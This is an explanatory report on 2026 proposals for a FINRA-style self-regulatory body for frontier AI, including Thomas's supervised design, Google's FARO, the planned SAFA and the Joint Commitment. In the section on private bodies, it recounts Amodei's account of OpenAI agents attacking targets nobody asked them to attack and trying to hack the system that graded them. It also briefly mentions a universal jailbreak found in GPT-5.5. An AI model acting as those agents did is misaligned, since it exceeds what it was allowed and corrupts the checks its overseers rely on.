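# Could an industry self-regulatory body for frontier AI survive in court and bind its members?

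## What a self-regulatory body is and what has been proposed for frontier AI

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, run or funded by an industry, that writes rules for its members and enforces them. In the United States, SROs oversee stockbrokers, futures traders, electricity grid operators and people who race horses. During 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models, took up the idea for their own industry, and parts of the US government considered it too. Whether such a body would survive in court, and whether companies would obey it when doing so cost them money, depends a good deal on the kind of SRO.

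An SRO's daily work is much like a government regulator's. Staff and committees draft rules, which for AI might set the tests that a model must pass before release. Inspectors examine members' records and practices. If they find a breach, the body can fine, suspend or, in the worst cases, expel the member. The consequences of expulsion vary widely. A stockbroker that loses its membership has to stop trading, whereas a company that leaves an ordinary trade association may lose little more than a seat at meetings.

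A supervised SRO draws its powers from a statute, and a government agency can review its rules and penalties. Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) gives its key features as mandatory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency that can direct or veto what the SRO does. A private standards body has no statute or supervising agency behind it, only the agreement of the companies that form it. The US nuclear industry set one up after the Three Mile Island accident (Thomas, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, 2026). But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency, also oversees that industry closely, so the private body has never had to regulate it alone.

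People who write about AI do not always distinguish between the two kinds. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, a June 2026 white paper, cites among its examples the supervised SROs for brokers and the electricity grid, but also the American Medical Association, which doctors do not have to join.

Most of the proposals for AI use the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit organization that regulates more than 3,000 broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Every brokerage firm has to belong. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which Thomas says is almost as large as the SEC's. Its rules cover subjects from ethical conduct and record-keeping to money laundering, and its penalties range from fines to a permanent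 bar from the business. A member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board currently has twelve governors from outside the industry and ten from within it.

Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, each with far more political weight than a typical broker. That number is a guess, because there is no settled definition of a frontier developer, the kind of company the body would govern. For now, Thomas would include anyone who maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models reach. Anthropic has proposed a test based on a company's finances.

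### Three senses of "bind"

Nearly everyone who proposes an SRO for AI wants it to bind its members, but "bind" can refer to a promise with no legal force, a contract that the parties can enforce against each other, or a rule with the force of law. To see the difference, suppose a developer has accepted a rule that each new model must undergo a set of biological-risk tests before release. When a rival is about to launch, the developer releases its own model with half of the tests unfinished.

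If a developer has only made a promise, nobody can take it to court for breaking it. Rivals may complain, staff may resign and the government may be annoyed, but the developer can decide how much that matters. Thomas points out that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and that OpenAI, under the same pressure, cut its testing time before release. Both companies had acted alone. A promise that several rivals make together might last longer, since each has some assurance about the others, but each would still be tempted to break it first.

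The other parties to a contract can enforce it. If a developer signed a membership agreement, the body could impose any penalty the agreement contains, such as a fine or the withdrawal of a safety certificate, and could sue for breach if the developer refused to pay. Like any contract, the agreement would bind only the companies that signed it, and a member that disliked the rules could resign on the terms the agreement allows. A court is also more likely to award money than to order a model off the market. Finally, one of the parties must be willing to sue, and members may not be, because each expects to need some leniency itself one day.

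A rule with the force of law binds a developer whether or not it consents. Thomas works through nearly the same case, in which a model scores above a threshold on a biological-risk benchmark and the rules then require the results of further tests before deployment. If the developer deploys the model without them, the SRO can suspend it and impose fines that carry the force of federal law. If the SRO does nothing, a supervising agency with its own enforcement powers could sue to have the model suspended. The developer can appeal to the SRO's board, then to the agency and then to a federal court. It cannot resign from the SRO and carry on, because the statute requires every frontier developer to be a member.

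Only a supervised SRO can make this last kind of rule. A private standards body can at most bind its members through a contract that a court would enforce, and without one it has only their promises.

### The proposals of 2026

When the debate began, the industry already had a common organization, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates its members' work on risk. By April 2026, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it. Thomas calls it a "proto-SRO". It has no statutory authority, no agency supervises it, and membership is voluntary.

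On 29 April Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed that Congress create a supervising agency and require every AI company above a certain size to join an SRO. The agency would recognize the Forum as that SRO.

The companies published their own frameworks in June. OpenAI's came out on 2 June, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, and would write into federal law much of what California, New York and Illinois had passed or were considering, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also lists among its building blocks the pre-release tests that developers already run with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a framework like the one the Federal Aviation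 Administration uses to supervise airlines and aircraft makers, SiliconANGLE reported. Only Google adopted the FINRA structure, proposing a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, that the industry would back and the federal government would oversee. But the audits that FARO would verify would be voluntary, according to Google's announcement of its white paper (Walker 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*).

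In June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for a time, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these interventions excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. A standing body with known rules looks more attractive to a company after improvised interventions like these, which may explain some of the enthusiasm that followed.

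Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, brought the idea into general discussion on 14 July with a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was "probably only a few short years away", and called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, funded mostly by industry and supervised by the federal government. Developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would at first be voluntary, a promise in the terms used above. Once the process had proved itself, passing it would become a legal condition of deployment in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide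 slowdown if the dangers grew, he told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Three days later, on 17 July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It remained unclear how the body would be funded and what the SEC would do. Separately, on 23 July, a bipartisan group in the House proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

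Official interest in a supervised body peaked with the Treasury-backed plan. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the order stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had opposed it, and that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The two accounts are consistent but should count as one source, because both relay the same report in The Information, a technology news site, which relied on unnamed people.

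The three companies did as the White House had reportedly asked. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The three companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft. According to 李, they intend the new body to have more power to act than the Forum, but have not yet decided whether it will test models itself.

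Within a week the White House had its own document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The four-point plan centres on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes its legal force fairly accurately, since the document is a promise. That helps explain why Meta and Nvidia signed, even though their chief executives had reportedly fought the executive order. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In October,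 *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the document as a path toward self-regulation but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

As of early December 2026, the newest public accounts of SAFA appear to date from late September, and the companies' target date has not yet passed. Congress does not appear to have given any AI body powers like FINRA's, and a supervised SRO in the full sense cannot exist without a statute. For now, frontier AI has the Forum, a set of promises, and a private body in preparation.

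### What the answer turns on

A body with FINRA's powers would punish companies with the backing of federal law, so a court would have to decide whether, and on what terms, a private organization may exercise government power. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas addresses this question in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Frazier starts from the view that existing government systems are ill-suited to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging developers' safeguards. That is a reason to want outside expertise, but it does not show that the Constitution allows the experts to exercise government power.

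SAFA, as the companies have planned it, would have no such power, so that objection applies less to it. Its main problem is antitrust law, which polices the sort of agreement SAFA would involve, in which rivals agree on how and when to sell their products. In September Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A statute could exempt a supervised SRO from antitrust liability, but a private body has to defend its rules on their merits, possibly against a competitor that those rules kept out of the market.

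A body that survived in court would still have to get its members to follow its rules. Stan notes that the three companies have not said what enforcement powers SAFA would have, and Thomas found that enforcement was also the least developed part of the proposals for a supervised body. The developer with the half-tested model will want to know what penalty it would face for releasing early, and whether anyone is able and willing to impose it.

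## The case for a supervised body created by statute

Those who want Congress to create a FINRA for AI start with competition between developers. A company that tests for longer releases its model later and loses customers in the meantime. It may then lose the investors who would have paid for the computing power behind its next model. Thomas argued in April that developers will therefore keep giving up safety a little at a time until something holds them all to the same standard. Compulsory membership would do that, because a developer that finished its biological-risk tests would no longer lose customers to a rival that skipped them.

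The argument so far supports binding rules, which an ordinary government agency could also write. Industry should do part of the job because it has knowledge and speed that the government lacks. Much of what a regulator would need to understand, such as how a developer trained its model, is secret or not written down, and government pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret it. Rules also go out of date quickly. Thomas's example is that a framework written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, added in a discussion of the company's plan on the podcast *Scaling Laws* that a law can stay fixed for years while models advance every few months (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Even the European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious attempt at direct regulation, leaves technical standards to private bodies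 made up mostly of industry participants, as Thomas points out.

Thomas thinks lawsuits after the event would not fill the gap. Some harms that developers warn about are irreversible, and a company that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway has little reason to worry about the size of the damages. The rules therefore have to apply before release.

The industry would draft those rules because it has the knowledge, and an agency would approve, rewrite or replace them because the industry cannot be trusted alone. At FINRA, minor rule changes take effect at once and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them, while a wholesale revision often takes a few months. Thomas would put updates to AI testing benchmarks on the faster track. Frazier was less sure that the speed would last, since the SEC has tightened its control over FINRA over the years, and asked whether Google's body might become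 another slow bureaucracy. Walker replied that its designers should learn from existing bodies. Giving the agency more power to check the industry would also give it more chances to cause delay, but Walker did not say how far it should be able to intervene.

### Thomas's design

In July, Thomas described how such a body would work in far more detail than Hassabis or Google had. The proposed membership threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is temporary, because the size of a training run is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The agency would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. The SRO could only advise on these decisions, since existing members would be tempted to set the threshold to suit themselves.

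Google considers a count of operations both too broad and too narrow. It would accept 10²⁶ operations as a placeholder until either FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory office of the Commerce Department, wrote a capability standard. Hassabis would use benchmarks from the start and let the body choose them. Google and Hassabis would both give the body more say over its membership than Thomas would. Membership determines who bears the costs of compliance and who votes on the rules.

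On Thomas's board, independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. The member companies would elect the industry governors jointly, which would make it harder for one company to push through rules that mainly hurt its rivals. In April Thomas wanted a seat for every company, and would still allow that for a transitional period. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of each group of governors, and the agency could veto the choice. Hassabis wants leading technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on the board. Thomas thinks political judgment and experience of adversarial oversight matter more than scientific eminence.

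After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas concludes that any supervising agency will now follow the party in power, so the system's independence has to come from the private board. The board's governors would therefore serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

An SRO left to itself might write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. To prevent this, Thomas would combine two existing powers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the SRO for the electricity grid to propose a standard on a particular matter, but cannot penalize an inadequate response. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the SROs it supervises. The AI agency could both order rules and change them. If it asked for a rule on biological-risk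 testing and the members sent back a weak one, or nothing, by the deadline in the statute, it could impose its own. That gives the members a reason to write a serious draft. To stop the agency from taking over the drafting altogether, Thomas would limit the subjects on which it could edit rules, require it to give reasons and let the SRO challenge it in court. The agency would have to approve every new rule in any case, because under the constitutional rule called the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may use government power only if it is subordinate to a government agency.

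SRO examiners would audit developers' work from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. The audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally. If a developer disputed a finding, it and the SRO would first try to agree on a remedy. Formal decisions would be rare, and the developer could appeal them. In April, Thomas had the SRO suspending models. In the July version, Thomas expects the SRO to impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and leaves suspensions and substantial fines to the agency.

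A levy on companies that sell compute would fund the SRO, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas had earlier suggested fees from the developers. The levy would reach foreign and open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) when they run on American infrastructure, and it would make the SRO less dependent on any one developer. But Google is both a frontier developer and one of the largest sellers of compute, so it would still be an important source of funds. Thomas proposes that the statute set a minimum and a maximum for the levy.

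Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote or a board seat. Their staff could not get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, and Thomas does not think Congress would let a Chinese company vote on American rules. For a closed foreign model, cloud hosts and resellers could offer access only after the SRO certified the version on sale in the United States. Open-weight models are harder to regulate because their developers have no incentive to cooperate. Thomas would have the agency keep a register of models that had passed publicly funded tests. American companies could deploy only those and would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards.

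Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still get around all this, though business use accounts for most of the volume and would be easier to control. The commercial objection may be more serious. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American models. According to Claims Journal, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Google's long-term answer is for each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' results.

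### Which agency should supervise

The proposals differ most over which agency would supervise the body. The plan that Bessent helped develop would use the SEC. The energy commission already supervises the grid's SRO under a statute, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises horse racing's, so Fortune (2026) was wrong to describe the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to SROs and oversee them. The SEC's existing powers concern the securities business, so it would need a new statute to supervise AI developers. It has long experience of supervising SROs, but Thomas objects that it lacks the technical staff and the security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

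The choice of the SEC makes more sense because the plan was also meant to address Wall Street's concerns. According to Claims Journal, the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI companies tired of improvised interventions, and the two industries would set safety standards jointly. Thomas's board reserves no seats for banks or other businesses that AI might put at risk.

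Google would accept the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as supervisor. Hassabis names no supervisor, but wants the body to work with "appropriate federal agencies" and the national laboratories on tests that affect national security. Thomas initially wanted a new agency, partly to avoid the political baggage of the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission. By July a new agency looked like the hardest option to get through Congress, and it could take years to set up. Thomas now prefers to build on CAISI, the Commerce Department office that already tests models, by separating its evaluation work from NIST and giving it supervisory powers. Joseph Hoefer, a principal at the firm Monument Advocacy, also suggests Commerce in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

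The Commerce Department traditionally promotes the industries it deals with, which makes it an awkward regulator. Thomas accepts this, arguing that no agency is now truly independent of the president. Even so, expertise seems the better basis for choosing the agency. An agency can learn from the SEC's example how to review an SRO's rules, but not how to evaluate a frontier model.

### Could Congress equip an ordinary agency instead?

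Thomas admits that the SRO structure is not strictly necessary. Congress could let an ordinary agency hire outside the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, and charge the industry for its budget, and could exempt it from the usual timetable for public comment on new rules. But Thomas argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator these features, and that it instead sets up an SRO when it wants expertise and speed.

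That claim is too strong. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the part of the Treasury that supervises national banks, sets its own pay scales and gets most of its funding from fees on those banks. Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines, and in return the agency commits to review deadlines. Neither agency pays its staff close to $1 million a year, Thomas's benchmark for a good AI engineer, and both generally follow ordinary rulemaking procedure. The claim is therefore more plausible for very high salaries and procedural exemptions than for funding. Even then, it is a prediction about political will, and Thomas gives no example of Congress considering such an agency for AI and refusing.

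An SRO would not remove the government's hiring problem either. An agency needs people who understand biological testing to judge a draft rule on it, and to write a better one if the draft is weak. It would need fewer of them than a regulator that did everything itself, and Thomas expects a dozen developers to be easier to watch than 3,000 brokers. But according to 李, some of the people planning SAFA reportedly doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex testing, and Thomas would make CAISI responsible for supervision as well.

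Thomas thinks a bill could pass because each side needs the other. The industry wants federal law to override state AI laws, and safety advocates want enforceable rules. A bipartisan House draft in June would have given the industry a three-year override, but a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles that look to the federal government for testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her approach sounds closer to direct regulation than to an SRO.

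Thomas suggests that, while Congress deliberates, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, with an exemption from antitrust law. The act lets the government organize private industry for national defence. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed standards approved by CAISI. The executive order that stalled in the White House would also have bypassed Congress. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* described the draft as calling for an SRO for companies that produce state-of-the-art models.

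Companies still faced regulation after the order stalled. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) described the administration's approach as de facto licensing under an unpublished framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. This supports Thomas's argument that the realistic alternative to an SRO is improvised government action. However, a published statute creating an ordinary regulator would also end the improvisation.

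### What the proposals leave open

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, accept that a FINRA-style body reporting to the SEC could be reasonable, but they think the harder questions are who would pay for it and what it would be allowed to see. Companies now grant access to their models at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want developers to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models used only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

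The council proposal would also keep AI companies' money from influencing the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Industry would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. This goes further than requiring an independent majority on the board. Thomas's case for an SRO depends on the industry's ability to write good rules quickly, and the council proposal would take much of that work away from the industry. The council would be better protected against capture, but it would have to find its expertise elsewhere, and the proposal acknowledges that people able to test frontier models are scarce and increasingly work for private companies.

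The council would face a secrecy problem FINRA never had. Test results that show how a model could attack a power grid are dangerous information, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies. The council proposal calls for rules on classified findings to be in place before the first one arrives. It also warns that the science of testing is immature, and would have the council certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single model's score on a given day.

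Google's plan also begins with processes. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and auditors would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. The developer could respond to the findings before the auditors finalized their report, which would go to FARO confidentially. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing. The company from the earlier example, which launches with half of its biological-risk tests unfinished, would be making a false attestation if its framework required all of them. If the framework was vague, the company might have broken no clear rule. Google expects audits against common standards once those exist.

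Supporters of a supervised SRO make several concessions. Thomas accepts that securities SROs have had scandals and that the industry might capture the body, though every form of regulation runs that risk. Hoefer would let any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. In a forum post introducing the April article, *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, Thomas wrote that "many details on adaptation and governance are still unspecified".

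The July design filled in many of them, but enforcement is still its least developed part. Thomas expects the SRO to act because some member will always gain from a rule being enforced against a rival, and because the agency could punish the SRO for neglecting its duty. Both incentives are plausible, but the first would weaken if a dozen companies each expected to need leniency later, and the second depends on an agency that the president controls. None of Thomas, Hassabis or Google specifies how large the fine would be for releasing a model that was only partly tested.

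## The case for a private body formed by agreement

A supervised SRO needs a statute, and in the autumn of 2026 Congress seemed unlikely to pass one soon. Duball reported that President Trump opposed federal AI legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson described consensus on the subject as "elusive". Supporters of a private standards body would rather not wait. Developers already test their own models, and a few companies can agree on common rules much faster than Congress can pass a law. They can also correct a bad rule without new legislation.

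Speed matters most to people who think the danger is close. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for thinking it is. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. Second, a group of OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source code. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the entire internet. On that timetable, a law passed in 2027 that gave an agency a year to write the rules would come too late.

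Under the remedy Amodei calls pacing, companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Each company would first give a team of embedded evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that the team could report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

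The agreement between companies depends on the evaluators, because a developer that promises to finish its biological-risk tests before release will want independent confirmation that its rivals are finishing theirs. But Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, so the essay does not make a case for private agreement alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also thinks that good practices can spread without any rule. He describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, and his claim is in tension with Anthropic's own decision to drop a safety guarantee when competitors were moving ahead.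 Reputation probably works best for practices that burden a company less than losing a good researcher would, and delaying a major release by a month is a far greater burden than that.

OpenAI had been discussing a standards body with Anthropic and Google before Amodei's first essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 23 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the UN Security Council that the company would move more slowly and asked for national and international standards, Stan reported. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* had earlier given a more practical reason for common standards. It introduces Appia, an effort to turn international standards and existing frameworks into criteria that outside assessors can apply. An assessor who examines two developers' models may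 now have to work from two different sets of promises. Common criteria would make the results comparable and let others reuse them. OpenAI also called for a durable US framework and a stronger CAISI, so it was not offering private standards as a substitute for federal action.

### Standards and auditors in place of a regulator

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to having any federal AI regulator. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that since *Trump v. Slaughter* such a regulator would answer to the White House, like every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. Trump had just posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Senator Bernie Sanders wants a cabinet agency, Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release, and the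 Treasury wants its FINRA for AI. Gadinis points out that the regulator in each plan would ultimately answer to an official whom the president can fire at will. Thomas responded to the same decision by strengthening the SRO's private board, whereas Gadinis would leave out the supervising agency.

A private body formed by agreement would build on what companies already do. Every major developer publishes a framework naming the capabilities that would stop a launch, and outsiders now test models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, found and published a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Microsoft's internal reviewers of sensitive uses have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But Gadinis argues that the companies cannot supply an independent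 check that they followed their own procedures. OpenAI relied on a non-profit board to restrain its chief executive, and the board failed to do so. Gadinis therefore wants a written standard that every frontier developer must satisfy and auditors to verify that each one does.

Gadinis understates the role of governments in some of this evidence. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and California law now requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks. Gadinis also cites Anthropic's decision in April to confine its most capable model to a small group of cybersecurity partners, but the company widened access in July only after the federal government approved.

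Gadinis takes the design from accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and they ran it as a club for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognize the committee's rules unless it changed. Since 2001 the people who write the standards have worked full-time, had no ties to accounting firms, and been paid by a foundation they do not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

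The history supports Gadinis's argument that a private body can become independent of the industry that pays for it, but it also shows that the accountants needed governments. The club reformed because the SEC could withhold something it wanted, and companies follow the standards because national laws require them to. In the United States, Congress went further after Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, collapsed. It put the auditors of public companies under a dedicated regulator. A board like the one in London could keep a president from dictating AI standards, but a government would still have to make developers follow them.

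### What SAFA would do

SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would test the private route. It would concentrate on testing and auditing rather than general ethical principles, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). It would support third-party testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices and set qualifications for independent auditors of models and laboratories.

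The work on earlier promises could make a real difference. Suppose a developer has promised only to test its models for biological risks. If it releases one with half of the usual tests unfinished, it can still claim to have kept its word. SAFA could specify which tests count and when a developer must complete them. An accredited auditor could then report that half were missing, which would at least settle whether the developer had broken its promise. But none of the planned work would limit how fast companies develop new models, so SAFA would deliver only part of the coordination that Amodei wants.

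Some members of the working group want to add tests to those that CAISI already runs, 李 reports, but the group has not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself or how the two bodies would divide the work. It also has not decided who could join. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. The planners do not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and that open-source developers would have little say in its standards. The penalties for breaking a rule are also unknown.

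The companies have at least thought about who might run the body. People under discussion for the leading posts include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. 金融界 reports that the companies have approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, while 李 cautions that they had not formally approached everyone on the list. Well-known leaders with ties to both parties could help the body survive a change of administration, but they could not make up for any powers it lacked.

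SAFA does not yet exist. Its launch is planned for early December, and the companies do not appear to have admitted members or adopted standards. 李 reports that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the plan and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution.

### The promises signed so far

The one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed in September, is by contrast finished. It sets out four layers of protection, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Each company would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and would give its oversight staff enough authority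 to prevent unauthorized hacking. Outside evaluators would assess the company, and an independent board committee would review reports on how well the controls were working.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and its wording supports nothing stronger. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the Treasury-led committee that reviews foreign investment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the agreement says the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a clause. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. A signatory that released a half-tested model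 would therefore not have broken the agreement. The Biden administration's 2023 voluntary commitments had no legal force either, but Martin notes that they were more detailed.

The promise to meet may prove the most useful part, because it commits Meta, Nvidia and xAI, none of which is among SAFA's founders, to discussing standards with the three companies that are. Martin adds that Trump's signature could suggest that federal antitrust officials would tolerate such talks, although it is unclear whether Trump meant that. Supporters of the document consider it incomplete. Londono, at the Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" that still left questions of frontier AI governance open, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start".

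On 4 December the industry backed another set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland in September. The ten principles call for prudence at the frontier, human accountability and a fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in counting Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, while the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers only to participants. The difference matters little in practice, because the foundation's stated aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" and the principles include no means of enforcement.

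### The legal attraction and its price

The main legal advantage of a private standards body is that it faces fewer constitutional limits, because the Constitution mostly restrains the government. The private nondelegation doctrine limits how private bodies may use government power, and the Appointments Clause governs the choice of officers who hold it. A body that applies only the rules its members have accepted holds no government power, so it largely avoids both objections. A company that had agreed to publish its test results would also find it hard to argue that the government had forced it to speak.

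The protection would weaken if the government became more involved. If a federal agency pressed a developer to join SAFA, or refused to buy any model that SAFA had not approved, the developer might argue that SAFA was acting on the government's behalf. If Congress made SAFA's standards compulsory, the constitutional objections would apply in full. Antitrust law applies however involved the government is, because SAFA's members would be competitors making an agreement.

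A private SAFA would avoid these objections, but it would have no authority over a company that never joined. It could not demand the company's records, fine it or stop it from releasing a model. Members might give SAFA some authority over themselves by contract, but they would still have to compete with companies that had not. If Meta stayed out and released a model with no biological-risk tests, SAFA could do little more than complain, and its members would face the commercial pressure that Thomas describes. Martin doubts that companies will move money from capabilities to safety unless it earns as much there. Anthropic's operating loss in 2025 was $8 billion, so even a developer that sincerely wants to slow down has limited ability to do so alone. A private agreement is therefore most likely to last while its members are well ahead of other developers. The success of the Chinese model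 Kimi K3 suggests that they cannot count on keeping such a lead for long.

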